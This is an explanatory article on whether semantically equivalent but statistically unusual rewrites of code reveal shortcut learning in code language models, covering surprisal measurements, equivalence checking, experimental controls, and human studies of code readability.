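# Do improbable but equivalent rewrites of code expose statistical shortcuts in code models?

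## Probable code, equivalent rewrites and what a changed answer can show

A language model of code is a statistical model, today nearly always a large neural network, trained on programs people wrote. Given part of a program, it estimates which text is likely to come next or fill a gap. Programmers use these models to complete code, find and repair bugs, and explain unfamiliar programs.

People write most computations in a few habitual ways, although programming languages allow many more. For example, most programmers strongly prefer `i = i+1` to `i = 1+i`, although both do the same thing (Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues, 2019, *Do People Prefer “Natural” code?*). An *equivalent rewrite*, or semantics-preserving transformation, changes a program's code but not its behavior on any input. An *improbable rewrite* is an equivalent rewrite to which a model trained on human code gives a lower probability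 than it gives the original.

Pairs of this kind allow an experiment in which the behaviour stays fixed while the text becomes less familiar. If a model answers correctly about the original but wrongly about the rewrite, it may have relied on what programs usually look like rather than on what this program does. Other causes can produce the same result, and much of the work in this field goes into distinguishing between the possible explanations.

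### How a model assigns probabilities to code

Models read text as tokens, which are short units such as the keyword `if`, the operator `<`, a bracket, a name or a piece of a name. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it:

p(a₁ a₂ … aₙ) = p(a₁) × p(a₂ | a₁) × … × p(aₙ | a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

The simplest way to estimate these factors is to count. An n-gram model uses only the last n − 1 tokens. If the sequence `i = i` occurs 1,000 times in the training code and `+` follows it 900 times, a 4-gram model gives `+` a probability of 0.9 after that sequence. Practical versions also reserve a little probability for sequences that never occurred in training. A neural network uses a learned function instead of counts and can use far more context, but it also outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some models,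 such as CodeBERT, learn to predict a hidden token from the text on both sides of it instead of from the preceding text alone.

*Surprisal* turns a probability into a measure of how unexpected a token is:

surprisal(t) = −log₂ p(t | context)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and a token the model is certain of has 0. The average over all tokens of a text is the cross-entropy, and 2 raised to that average is the perplexity. Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025), in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, use perplexity to measure a model's confidence and find that it varies with the programming language and the model. A surprisal figure therefore means little on its own, and the useful comparison is between the original and the rewrite under the same model. A rewrite that is improbable for one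 model may not be improbable for another.

The expectation that human code has low surprisal goes back to *On the Naturalness of Software* by Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012). They compared ten Java projects with two standard collections of English text. For each, they trained n-gram models on 90% of the text, measured average surprisal on the remaining 10%, and repeated this with ten different splits. For English, surprisal fell from about 10 bits per token with a model that ignored context to just under 8 bits with a model that used a lot of it. For Java, it fell much lower, to under 2 bits in some cases. Going from eight bits to two is like going from a choice among 256 equally likely tokens to a choice among four. The field calls this repetitiveness and predictability of human-written code *naturalness*.

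Java's rigid grammar does not explain all of its predictability. If it did, a model trained on one Java project would predict another project as well as its own, but Hindle and colleagues found lower surprisal within a project than across projects for all ten projects. Casalnuovo and colleagues also report earlier work that removed keywords, operators and delimiters from code and the corresponding grammatical words from English. This widened the gap in surprisal between the two to between 4 and 8 bits. Casalnuovo and colleagues explain that programmers write for other programmers as well as for machines, and so choose forms their readers will recognise. Formally, if C₁ … Cₙ are all the ways to write a computation M, then for some form Cᵢ the probability p(Cᵢ | M) is much higher than for the others. Measurements of the improbability of particular rewrites mostly support this.

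A model trained on such a corpus learns strong expectations about the form of code, and may also learn a good deal about its behaviour. In ordinary code the usual form and the usual behaviour occur together, so a correct answer about such code reveals little about which of them the model used.

### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe this problem for neural networks in general, defining shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder testing conditions. Their toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scores well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy drops to chance when the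 shapes appear elsewhere, because it learned their position rather than their shape.

In that example, a model could pass the ordinary test by going by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). No amount of test data from the same source can show which rule it uses. That requires data for which the rules give different answers, which machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution data. Geirhos and colleagues add that which rule counts as the intended one is a human judgement. That judgement can be awkward for pictures, since a familiar background is real evidence about what an object is. It is easier for code, at least for questions about what a program computes, because the rules of the programming language determine the answer.

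A *shortcut* in code is a cue that predicts the right answer on ordinary programs but doesn't make it right. A function called `find_max` usually returns the largest element, so a model could answer many questions about it from the name. A model could also use subtler regularities, such as which operator usually follows `while low`. An equivalent rewrite can remove or reverse the cue without changing the right answer.

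Software engineers had long used the same idea on ordinary programs, under the name metamorphic testing. It lets them test a program without knowing the correct output for every input. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of x can still check that a program gives the same value for x and for π − x. In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies that apply the method to models of code, all of which used it to test robustness. They note that the literature is fragmented, partly because the same procedure is also called adversarial attack, counterfactual example and obfuscation.

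### One function and its rewrites

The function below adds up a list of numbers, counting any number above a limit as the limit itself. For the list `[3, 8, 5]` and the limit 6, it returns 3 + 6 + 5 = 14.

```python
def capped_sum(values, limit):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(values)):
        if values[i] < limit:
            total = total + values[i]
        else:
            total = total + limit
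    return total
```

*Renaming* replaces identifiers, the names that the programmer chose, and leaves everything else alone:

```python
def capped_sum(var1, var2):
    var3 = 0
    for var4 in range(len(var1)):
        if var1[var4] < var2:
            var3 = var3 + var1[var4]
        else:
            var3 = var3 + var2
    return var3
```

Renaming is by far the most common of the four rewrites shown here in research. A survey table in *Auto-SPT* (2025) covers eleven earlier studies, of which ten renamed variables, five swapped if-else branches and three converted between kinds of loop. Studies differ greatly in how much they rename. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for the repair of Java programs, changes one identifier per program to keep the disturbance small. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) replace every identifier with names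 drawn from popular Python projects in proportion to how often they occur there, so the new names are common in general but don't fit the code around them.

An *operand swap* exchanges the two sides of a comparison and adjusts the operator:

```python
        if limit > values[i]:
```

A *block swap* exchanges the two branches and negates the condition:

```python
        if not (values[i] < limit):
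            total = total + limit
        else:
            total = total + values[i]
```

Conversion of the *for loop to a while loop* spells out the counting that `range` did before:

```python
def capped_sum(values, limit):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(values):
        if values[i] < limit:
            total = total + values[i]
        else:
            total = total + limit
        i = i + 1
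    return total
```

*SCRBench* (2026) converts loops over a range in this way. Its rule sets the variable to the start of the range, uses `<` or `>` in the end test depending on whether the loop counts up or down, and keeps the body. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents, which are systems that let a model work through a whole code repository over many steps. It uses a different rule, which handles loops over any kind of collection. This rule fetches elements one at a time inside an endless loop and leaves the loop when Python signals that none remain. The result is longer and much stranger than the `while` loop above, so two studies that both report a loop conversion may have shown their models quite different code.

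Mahmud and colleagues implement fourteen rewrites for Python. Some imitate a developer's everyday tidying, and others insert code that does nothing. The table lists several, each with a case where a careless version would change the program's behaviour.

| Rewrite | What changes | Where a careless version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering a sum | `a + b` becomes `b + a` | Text strings and lists, for which order matters |
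| Splitting a conjunction | `if A and B` becomes an `if` inside an `if` | An `else` branch, which needs a copy at both levels |
| Unrolling a while loop | One pass of the loop body appears separately | Loops with an `else` clause, which an added `break` would suppress |
| Splitting a string | `"error"` becomes `"er" + "ror"` | Strings inside type annotations |
| Dead code | A block under `if False` | A position ahead of the function's documentation text, which programs can read |
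| Unread variable | An assignment whose value nothing uses | Functions that inspect their own local variables |

### Rewrites that only look equivalent

The block swap above keeps the original comparison and puts `not` in front of it. Many programmers would write the negation of "less than" more neatly, as "greater than or equal":

```python
        if values[i] >= limit:
            total = total + limit
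        else:
            total = total + values[i]
```

This is correct for whole numbers but not for floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store most fractional quantities. The format includes a value called NaN, "not a number", which stands for undefined results and sometimes for missing data. Peters (2016) wrote on Python's issue tracker that a NaN is neither less than, equal to, nor greater than any float, including itself. D'Aprano (2020), in *Python Language Reference Documentation*, explains that if x is NaN, then `3 < x`, `x < 3` and `x == x` are all false, while `x != x` is true.

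Given the list `[3, NaN]` and limit 6, the original function returns 9, because `NaN < 6` is false and it adds the limit to the total. In the neat version, `NaN >= 6` is also false, so the function takes the other branch, adds NaN to the total and returns NaN. The version with `not` and the operand swap both return 9.

The other rewrites can also change what the program does. If the loop body had contained a `continue` statement, which jumps straight to the next pass, the `while` version would have skipped `i = i + 1` and might never have stopped. Renaming the parameter `limit` breaks any call elsewhere in the program that uses `limit=6`.

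### How researchers check equivalence

Mahmud and colleagues say that a rewrite T preserves the behaviour of a program P if, on every input, P and T(P) return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same externally observable effects, and either both halt or both run forever. Applying several such rewrites in a row therefore also preserves the original program's behaviour. Equivalence on every input is hard to check. By a standard result of computability theory, no procedure can decide for all pairs of programs whether they are equivalent, so researchers combine partial methods.

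Researchers first write rules that state when each rewrite is safe, and the software applies a rewrite only where it can confirm those conditions. Before reordering a sum, Mahmud and colleagues infer the types of both operands, and they leave the sum unchanged if the inference is inconclusive. They also exclude chained comparisons from operand swaps and don't add methods to a class that controls its own list of methods. They report that such conditions are fairly easy to write for a short self-contained function but hard for a repository, where a program can redefine basic operations or examine its own structure. The rules also depend on their author's knowledge of the language, and an author who wrongly believes that `>=` is always the negation of `<` will introduce that error into thousands of programs.

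Tests can catch some of what the rules miss. The same group applied each of its fourteen rewrites, one at a time, at every eligible place in three Python projects and ran the projects' own test suites, which have roughly 10,000 to 20,000 tests each. No test outcome changed. The group acknowledges that this is not a proof, because a test suite covers only some inputs, and a suite without a NaN in it would have passed the faulty block swap. Tests also check only some of a program's behavior. *HEJ-Robust* includes rewrites that insert logging, which changes what a program prints, but its tests compare only return values, so they miss this change. The two programs are not equivalent under the strict definition, though they are close enough for a task that concerns return values.

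Spiess and colleagues check equivalence less thoroughly. They run each rewritten function only on the benchmark's original input and confirm that the output is the same. Their main task is *output prediction*, in which the model reads a program and an input and states what the program returns. A single run is enough to guarantee that the reference answer still holds for that input. It would not be enough if they gave the rewritten code new inputs, but they don't combine the two changes.

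The remaining method is to read the original and the rewrite side by side. This is slow, so it suits samples and suspicious cases. Readers are also biased by habit, so the version with `>=` looks right to them. Reading by hand is probably most useful for thinking up awkward inputs to test, such as an empty list or a NaN.

### Lower confidence and a changed answer

Suppose an experimenter hides the comparison operator in `values[i] < limit` and asks a model to fill it in from the surrounding code. The model gives `<` a probability of 0.9. The experimenter then does the same with the operand swap, `limit > values[i]`, where the correct operator is `>`, and the model gives it 0.4. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the kind that real studies do:

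- original: −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits
- rewrite: −log₂ 0.4 = 1.32 bits

Surprisal has risen by 1.17 bits, a large change for a single token. Suppose the rest of the probability in the rewrite is split between `<`, with 0.3, and all other tokens, with 0.3 combined. Then `>` is still the model's first choice, and the model has filled in both blanks correctly. Its confidence has fallen but its answer has not changed, so reporting one of these outcomes does not establish the other.

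The answer can also change while the surprisal of the correct operator stays the same. If the model gives `>` a probability of 0.4 and `<` a probability of 0.45, the surprisal of the correct operator, `>`, is still 1.32 bits, but the answer is now wrong because `<` is more probable.

A good model of human code should show this rise in surprisal, because programmers write one order of the operands more often than the other. Even a model that represented program behavior perfectly would give rare forms a lower probability if its task was to predict what people write. The changed answer is therefore more informative about the shortcut hypothesis, while the change in surprisal mainly shows that the rewrite was improbable.

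Many systems, however, don't always choose the most probable token but sample one at random according to the probabilities. With sampling, the model in the example would write the correct operator nine times in ten for the original and four times in ten for the rewrite. The drop in confidence would therefore produce more wrong answers, even though the ranking of the options stayed the same.

### From a changed answer to a shortcut

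If the original and the rewrite behave alike, and the correct answer depends only on behaviour, then a model that derives its answer from behaviour would give the same answer for both. When a model is right about the original and wrong about the rewrite, the inference is that something else in the original text helped it, and that this cue was missing or misleading in the rewrite. Each step of this inference can fail, and there is a control for each kind of failure.

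If the rewrite is not equivalent, the model may have been right both times and the reference answer wrong. The control is to check equivalence as described above and, whenever an answer changes, to run both versions on the input in question. Even a few faulty items can account for much of a small effect.

The correct answer may depend on more than the code's behaviour. Someone summarising the purpose of `capped_sum` loses useful information when `limit` is renamed `var2`. A human reader would also do worse on the renamed version, without relying on an illegitimate shortcut. The same holds for searching a large repository. It is sensible to search for a string that appears in a bug report, but Mahmud and colleagues note that searching for the whole string fails if a rewrite has split it. To control for this, researchers can choose a task whose answer depends only on execution, such as output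 prediction, or use rewrites that leave all names and strings in place. Operand swaps are especially suitable. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* that, apart from the operator, the swapped program contains the same tokens as the original in a different order, so a model cannot use the frequency of single tokens to determine which operator to restore.

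A model may also follow the program's behaviour imperfectly and make more mistakes when there is more to follow. In *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) set out to make programs harder while keeping them equivalent. Their tool adds threads, helper modules and calls to outside libraries, and it makes one short text-processing function 20 times more complex by their own measure. The design makes sense for their purpose, which is to learn how models cope with realistic complexity. It would be hard to interpret as a test for shortcuts, because a model that follows the program's behaviour imperfectly would also be expected to do worse on harder programs.

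To control for extra work, experimenters can favour rewrites that add none, match a strange rewrite with a familiar-looking one of the same length, or count the steps of execution. Spiess and colleagues count the decisions executed inside a program's loops. By their method, `capped_sum` has two per pass, one for the loop and one for the comparison, so the total for `[3, 8, 5]` is six. No single count captures everything that makes a program laborious to trace. The operand swap and the `while` version both leave the total at six, even though the `while` version adds an assignment to every pass.

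Random variation between runs can be mistaken for an effect of rewriting the code. A common measure is *invariance failure*, the share of originally correct answers that become wrong after an equivalent rewrite. For example, a model might answer every question correctly with probability 0.9, independently on each run and whatever the code looks like. It will get about 10% of its originally correct answers wrong on the second run, so the study will report an invariance failure of about 10% even though the code's form had no effect. Studies can control for this by running the unchanged programs again and measuring how many correct answers become wrong.

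For a single pair of runs, Spiess and colleagues use McNemar's test, which compares losses (right to wrong) with gains (wrong to right) and ignores programs whose result stayed the same. With 15 losses and 3 gains, the test statistic is (15 − 3)² / (15 + 3) = 8, well above the usual 5% threshold of 3.84. If nine programs had changed in each direction, the statistic would be zero despite the nine losses.

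When each run is expensive, the question becomes how to spend a fixed number of them. Mahmud and colleagues run an agent 20 times on each original repository and once on each of 20 different rewritten versions. They show that this beats repeated runs on fewer versions. With R runs in total and K runs per version, the variance of the estimated success rate is

(K σ² + ν) / R

where σ² is the spread in difficulty between versions and ν the average noise of a single run. The expression grows with K, so one run per version is best. A fresh version samples both kinds of randomness, and a repeated run samples only the agent's.

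The remaining explanation is *memorisation*. Because benchmarks circulate on the internet, a model may have seen an item, or its answer, in training, and a rewrite can then disrupt its recall of that item. Strictly speaking, this is a shortcut too, but it differs from reliance on coding habits and has different consequences. Memorised answers inflate a benchmark score and are little guide to how the model will handle a company's private code, whereas reliance on habit would also affect its answers on that code.

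The most direct control keeps the code the same and changes the input. Spiess and colleagues mutate each benchmark input into ten new ones of the same type and run the function to obtain the correct outputs. A model that had memorised the published answer should do worse on the new inputs. A drop is not quite proof of memorisation, since the new inputs may be harder; they mention that some may be longer.

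Another control is to test a model on code that cannot have been in its training data. Ahmed and colleagues could do this because the smaller models they studied had a public training set with a separate, de-duplicated test portion. Kotti and colleagues sampled projects under copyleft licences. Two model families exclude such code from training, according to their documentation, but Kotti and colleagues concede that they cannot confirm the same for most of their 18 models. The makers of large commercial models disclose little about training data, so new inputs and newly written programs are almost the only options for testing those models.

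Once these other explanations are ruled out, a shortcut is the most likely explanation, although the specific shortcut is still unidentified. The shortcut hypothesis also predicts that, among rewrites that add equal work, the less probable ones should cause more errors, and that rewrites that make an odd program more ordinary should cause few or none. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) reverses the experiment by keeping the text familiar and changing its meaning. The model receives explicit rules that swap the meanings of common operators, and a model that relies on the usual meanings will compute with those instead. In a companion condition, unfamiliar symbols carry the standard meanings. Both conditions require the model to use new rules, so a larger failure with the familiar symbols would suggest that their usual meanings interfere.

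A model that ignored all small changes would pass every equivalence test, so stable answers also need checking. *SCRBench* and *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) therefore include both rewrites that preserve behaviour and rewrites that alter it. One behaviour-altering rewrite in the second paper negates the condition of an if-else statement without swapping the branches. Applied to `capped_sum`, this changes the output for `[3, 8, 5]` and limit 6 from 14 to 20, so a model that still answers 14 has not followed the program.

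## How improbable rewrites are, and how people respond to them

Between 2018 and 2020, computer scientists and a linguist at the University of California, Davis, measured how much rewriting code lowers its probability. They rewrote expressions from real projects and compared the surprisal of the original and rewritten versions under models trained on other projects. They also asked programmers which version they preferred and how quickly they could work out its result.

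### Surprisal before and after a rewrite

In the largest of these studies, *Do Programmers Prefer Predictable Expressions in Code?* (2020), Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues started from the 1,000 most popular Java projects and the 1,000 most popular Python projects on GitHub. For each language, they kept the 30 projects with the most places to rewrite, trained their models on about 70% of these and tested them on the rest. The Java models were trained on about 118.5 million tokens of code and the Python models on 18.2 million.

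The rewrites were small. In Java, the researchers swapped the two sides of sums, products and comparisons, added or removed parentheses that did not affect the result, and shuffled the names of variables within a method. In Python, they only swapped comparisons. They did not change expressions that contained function calls, since a call can change a variable that the rest of the expression uses. They reordered sums of three or more terms only when the terms were whole numbers, because floating-point rounding makes the result depend on the order.

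Their main model was a 6-gram model. A second version, the cache model, gave extra weight to sequences that had already appeared in the same file. For a third version, they replaced names and most literal values with generic labels to test whether the preference was for an arrangement or for particular words. They also trained a small transformer, the type of neural network used in today's large language models.

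The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the median rise in surprisal after each rewrite, in bits per token. The average covers only tokens that occur in both versions, so it leaves out parentheses that the rewrite added or removed. The transformer splits words into pieces, so its figures are on a slightly different scale from the others.

| Rewrite | Cases | 6-gram | 6-gram with cache | 6-gram, names hidden | Transformer |
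|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in a sum or product (Java) | 20,829 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 2.82 to 2.97 | 0.51 to 0.56 | 1.01 to 1.10 |
| Swap in a comparison (Java) | 133,845 | 1.17 to 1.22 | 1.91 to 1.96 | 1.70 to 1.72 | 0.46 to 0.48 |
| Swap in a comparison (Python) | 32,219 | 1.68 to 1.76 | 1.38 to 1.46 | 2.41 to 2.48 | not tested |
| Adding parentheses (Java) | 63,625 | 0.32 to 0.33 | 0.54 to 0.58 | 0.22 to 0.24 | 0.17 to 0.20 |
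| Removing parentheses (Java) | 9,717 | −0.03 to 0.01 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.20 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Shuffling names of variables of the same type (Java) | 17,930 methods | 0.68 to 0.81 | 0.84 to 0.97 | not applicable | not tested |
| Shuffling names across types (Java) | 48,160 methods | 1.61 to 1.73 | 2.23 to 2.33 | not applicable | not tested |

A rise of 0.75 bits per token means each token is on average 1.68 times less probable. Over a five-token expression, this adds up to 3.75 bits, or a factor of about 13. Operand swaps are therefore usually improbable rewrites, although they change no names and add no computation.

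Swaps still raise surprisal when names are hidden, so programmers have habits in how they arrange code, such as putting the variable before the number, as well as in the words they choose. The cache results for Java also show how much the surrounding file matters. A swapped sum is unusual in Java generally, and even more unusual in a file whose author always writes sums the other way round. Rewriting one line and leaving its neighbours alone may therefore produce a stranger program than rewriting every line in the same way. In Python the cache made the rise in surprisal smaller, which Casalnuovo and colleagues tentatively attribute to a style that Python programmers share across projects.

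Parentheses are the main exception. Removing redundant ones made no significant difference under the plain 6-gram model or the transformer, because large changes in both directions cancelled out. Casalnuovo and colleagues list the most extreme examples in the 2019 version of the study. Removing the parentheses from `time / (1000.0)` lowered the surprisal score by 13.9 bits, while removing them from `(c2 >> 4) & 0x0f`, which uses rare operators, raised it by 11.1 bits.

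The group's first, smaller study, *Is "Naturalness" a result of deliberate choice?* (Lee and Casalnuovo, 2018), found the opposite effect for adding parentheses. It trained models on a dozen Java projects and part of the Eclipse programming environment, and tested them on three projects, chosen partly because they contained many mathematical expressions. Under the plain model, adding parentheses made the code more predictable, with an effect size of −0.86 standard deviations. With names hidden, it made the code less predictable (0.37). Whether a type of rewrite is improbable can therefore depend on the corpus.

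Rewriting tended to raise surprisal less for expressions that were already unusual, and some of them became more predictable. For swaps in sums and products, the rise was 0.28 bits smaller for each extra bit of surprisal in the original. Some of this is probably a statistical artefact, since an expression with unusually high surprisal tends to move closer to the average after almost any change. Still, a rewrite can turn a programmer's unusual choice into the usual one.

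### Why programmers choose familiar forms

The theory that programmers choose familiar forms to help readers assumes that readers cannot execute every expression in their heads quickly and without mistakes. If they could, any correct form would serve them equally well.

Casalnuovo and colleagues compare code with English. People usually say "bread and butter", so a speaker who says "butter and bread" may be hinting that there was a lot of butter. It is hard to think of anything similar that a programmer could hint at by writing `i = 1 + i` instead of `i = i + 1`, so programmers have almost no reason to do it. This may be partly why code is more repetitive than English.

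The surprisal measurements fit this theory, but they also fit others. Programmers may choose a familiar form because it is easier to write, because a teacher used it, or because `a + b` is in alphabetical order. Casalnuovo and colleagues say that they cannot separate the writer's convenience from the reader's. They found almost no rules on these points in the projects' style guides, apart from one project that wanted the empty value `null` on the right of a comparison. To support the reader's role, they cite earlier evidence that open-source projects are more likely to accept contributions that resemble their existing code. The reason makes little difference for a model trained on this code, because it will learn the habit either way.

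### Rewrites that are equivalent but not improbable

Many robustness studies apply equivalent rewrites without checking whether the resulting code is unusual. Risse and Böhme (2023) checked this in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* because they wanted their rewritten programs to look like real code. They tested six models that predict whether a C function contains a security flaw. They applied eleven rewrites to the test functions and measured average surprisal, or cross-entropy, with a 2-gram model. Ten rewrites left it about the same or lowered it, and one, which replaced the names of a function's parameters with random tokens, raised it.

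That exception did little harm, costing the detectors about one percentage point of accuracy or less. The most damaging rewrites were among those that had not raised cross-entropy:

- Changing the order of a function's parameters cost between 2.3 and 10.6 points, depending on the detector.
- Adding a call to a new function that returns nothing cost between 1.8 and 18.1 points.
- Pasting in code from the training set as a comment cost between 2.1 and 11.5 points.

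These failures still show that the detectors depend on text unrelated to the flaw, but they do not show that unusual code caused the failures. Familiar text in the wrong place can also mislead a model. The pasted comment, for example, consists of familiar code that accompanied a particular label in training, and a detector may respond to it for that reason.

The cross-entropy check is coarse. A 2-gram model uses only one preceding token, so reordering parameters barely changes its score, and code from the training set is bound to score well under a model trained on that set. Averaging over a whole function also hides small changes. If a swap adds 5 bits to a function of 200 tokens, the average rises by only 0.025 bits per token. A larger model might well give lower probabilities to some of these programs.

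Studies also differ in what counts as equivalent. Risse and Böhme require only that a rewrite leave the correct label unchanged. Reordering a function's parameters meets that condition, but it breaks every existing call to the function unless the calls change too.

An equivalent rewrite may therefore be less probable than the original, about as probable or more probable, and the type of rewrite does not determine which. Researchers testing the effect of unusual code need to measure surprisal for each pair of programs, at the tokens that changed and preferably under the model being tested. They should also state whether they use an average or a total, because adding parentheses always adds the surprisal of the parentheses themselves to the total, even when it makes the tokens around them easier to predict.

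### Which version people prefer

To see whether surprisal corresponds to anything in human judgement, Casalnuovo and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and admitted those who answered three questions about Java code correctly. Participants saw two equivalent lines, one as the developer wrote it and one rewritten, and chose the one they would rather write or would find easier to read. One pair was:

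```java
outPacket = new byte[10 + length];
outPacket = new byte[length + 10];
```

In the first experiment, 60 participants each saw 80 of 160 pairs. The researchers picked pairs with very large differences in surprisal under the 6-gram model. In half of them, the rewritten line was more predictable, so a general preference for developers' own code could not produce agreement with the model. Individual choices agreed with the model 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The majority choice agreed with the model for 80% of pairs with swapped comparisons, 65% with swapped sums and products, 67.5% with removed parentheses and 50% with added ones. People tended to prefer extra parentheses regardless of the model's scores.

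The second experiment used the transformer, with 59 participants and 128 pairs whose differences in surprisal ranged from small to large. Agreement rose to 66.6% of individual choices and 75% of majority choices, even though many of these pairs differed only slightly. Each additional bit of surprisal in the rewritten line multiplied the odds of choosing the original by about 1.11, so ten additional bits nearly tripled them. When the two lines were equally surprising, the odds still favoured the developer's original by about 1.5 to 1, so the developers' choices evidently had some appeal that the transformer's probabilities did not capture.

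Not everyone prefers the usual form. In the first experiment, the researchers tested participants' attention by asking whether `i < length` was preferable to `length > i` in a loop, a question they thought had an obvious answer. Ten of the 60 participants failed it. For the second experiment, the researchers replaced it with a question about pointless parentheses, which everyone passed.

### How quickly and accurately people work out the result

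People may prefer one form of code without understanding it better, so Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan tested understanding in *Does Surprisal Predict Code Comprehension Difficulty?* by asking people to work out what short pieces of Java do. They prepared 64 pairs, each with an original and a rewrite that differed greatly in surprisal, and again made the rewrite the more predictable version in half of them. Each participant answered 32 questions and saw only one version of any pair. The screen first showed the values of the variables for at least three seconds, and then the expression. The analysis covers 111 people who answered at least 20 questions correctly.

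People took an average of 21.8 seconds on the less surprising versions and 23.3 seconds on the more surprising ones, about 7% longer. The effect was about twice as large for questions with a typed answer, and not significant for true-or-false questions, which are easier to guess. The result for accuracy was inconclusive. The estimate was that people made more errors on surprising code, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of about 43% in the odds of a correct answer to a rise of about 16%.

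Results for individual pairs varied far more than these averages. Changing `hours * 60 * 60` to `60 * hours * 60` raised the median time by 22.5 seconds. Removing the parentheses around the division in `(2.0 / sampleSize) * (prediction - lb)` lowered surprisal, but the share of correct answers fell from 93.1% to 57.1%, perhaps because readers were unsure which operation came first. These are the most extreme of 64 pairs, and only about 28 people saw each version, so chance probably exaggerates these differences.

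At least one pair is also not fully equivalent. The paper's example pairs `x >= width / 3 * 2` with `x >= 2 * width / 3`. Both variables are integers, and Java drops the remainder when it divides integers. With a width of 7, the value in the experiment, both right-hand sides equal 4. With a width of 8, the first equals 4 and the second 5, so the comparisons disagree when x is 4. A correct swap would have been `2 * (width / 3)`. The researchers ran both versions of every pair on the values they showed to participants, so the expected answers were right. But the two versions here require different arithmetic, which could explain some of the difference in difficulty.

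### Perplexity and understandable code

In *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026) used three existing datasets and found no reliable relationship between the perplexity of a whole function and how hard it is to understand. One might expect such a relationship if surprising expressions slow people down a little.

In a dataset of 50 Java methods that people answered questions about, the correlation between a method's perplexity under the model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and its difficulty for people was 0.18. In a second dataset, of 20 short functions whose output people had to predict, it was 0.26. Neither correlation is statistically significant, but the samples are small enough that a modest relationship remains possible. With 50 methods, a correlation would have to reach about 0.28 to be significant. A third dataset contains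 171 changes that reviewers requested to make code easier to understand. The version before the change had the higher perplexity in 47% of cases, about what chance would give.

Rong and colleagues offer several explanations. A few tokens with very high values dominate a function's score, and many of these are rare names, numbers or type names that give readers no trouble. People also disagree about difficulty, and for half of the Java methods, between 40% and 60% of the answers were correct. The choice of model also matters. For the output-prediction functions where people mostly agreed, median perplexity correlated negatively with difficulty under every model tested, so the more predictable functions tended to be harder.

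This is compatible with the comprehension experiment, which compared two versions of the same line. Whole functions differ in much more than predictability, and a familiar-looking function can contain difficult logic. Rong and colleagues also cite brain recordings by Abdelsalam and colleagues (2025), in which surprisal at particular confusing spots in short programs corresponded to a response in the reader's brain. Surprisal thus seems to be a partial guide to where readers stumble, but a poor guide to how hard a whole function is.

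### Sensitivity to form in people and in models

People who can work out what code does still take longer when it is written in an unusual way, so some sensitivity to unusual form is compatible with understanding.

People and models may show the same difficulty in different ways. A person can take another second and a half to read an expression and still get it right. A model that must answer at once has a fixed amount of computation for each token, so the extra difficulty may make it answer wrongly. A model that writes out its reasoning first can take more steps, so its results are easier to compare with a person's.

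Models would show stronger evidence of a shortcut if they lost a lot of accuracy on rewrites that slow people only slightly. To show this, people and models would have to answer the same questions about the same pairs. The experiments described here did not do that, and their range for human accuracy is wide enough that people might also make noticeably more mistakes on surprising code.

### Whose style is the norm

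So far, code written by people has been the standard for what is usual. But programmers now use AI systems to write much of their code, and this code has its own style. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) show this in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* They collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, and had OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder write a new version of each from its description. The AI versions were about half as long and had about half as many branches.

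Improta and colleagues also trained n-gram models on code from each author, human or AI, and measured how well each model predicted the other authors' code. They chose n-gram models partly because a large neural model may have been trained on the code it scores. The AI systems' code was more repetitive than the human code, and it resembled other AI code more than it resembled human code. Some of this may be due to the set-up, since the AI systems worked from a short description without the surrounding project, whereas the human functions had been developed along with their projects. Newer systems may also write differently.

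The comparison does not cover operand order or redundant parentheses, so it does not show whether AI systems share people's habits in these respects. AI systems could well exaggerate these habits. If 95% of programmers write `i = i + 1`, a system that always picks the most probable form will write it every time. Improta and colleagues point out that AI-generated code ends up in public projects and then in the training data of later models, which would make the rare forms even rarer.

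This makes the choice of reference model more important in experiments on improbable rewrites. A model trained largely on AI-written code may give a human original a lower probability than a rewrite that matches an AI system's usual style. If researchers then scored both versions with an older model trained on human code, they would misidentify which one is unusual for the newer model.

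## Early models: predicted method names and hidden operators

Researchers began testing neural models of code with equivalent rewrites around 2019. The models in this section date from 2018 to 2023 and are far weaker than today's, so their scores are out of date. The experiments are still useful because researchers could often inspect the training data and the probabilities behind each answer.

Rabin, Wang and Alipour (2019), in *Testing Neural Program Analyzers*, took a short Java method that checks whether a number is prime and converted its `for` loop to a `while` loop. The model code2vec correctly named the original method `isPrime`, but it named the rewritten version `skip`, and `isPrime` was not among its five most probable names.

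### Naming a method from its body

Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) trained *code2vec* on about 14 million methods to predict each method's original name from its body alone. The software first turns the body into a syntax tree, which shows how its statements and expressions nest. It then lists paths through the tree from one token to another, for example from a variable to the number it is compared with. The model has a learned vector, or list of numbers, for each path and for the tokens at its ends. It combines these into a weighted average that represents the whole method, then picks the best-fitting name from a fixed list.

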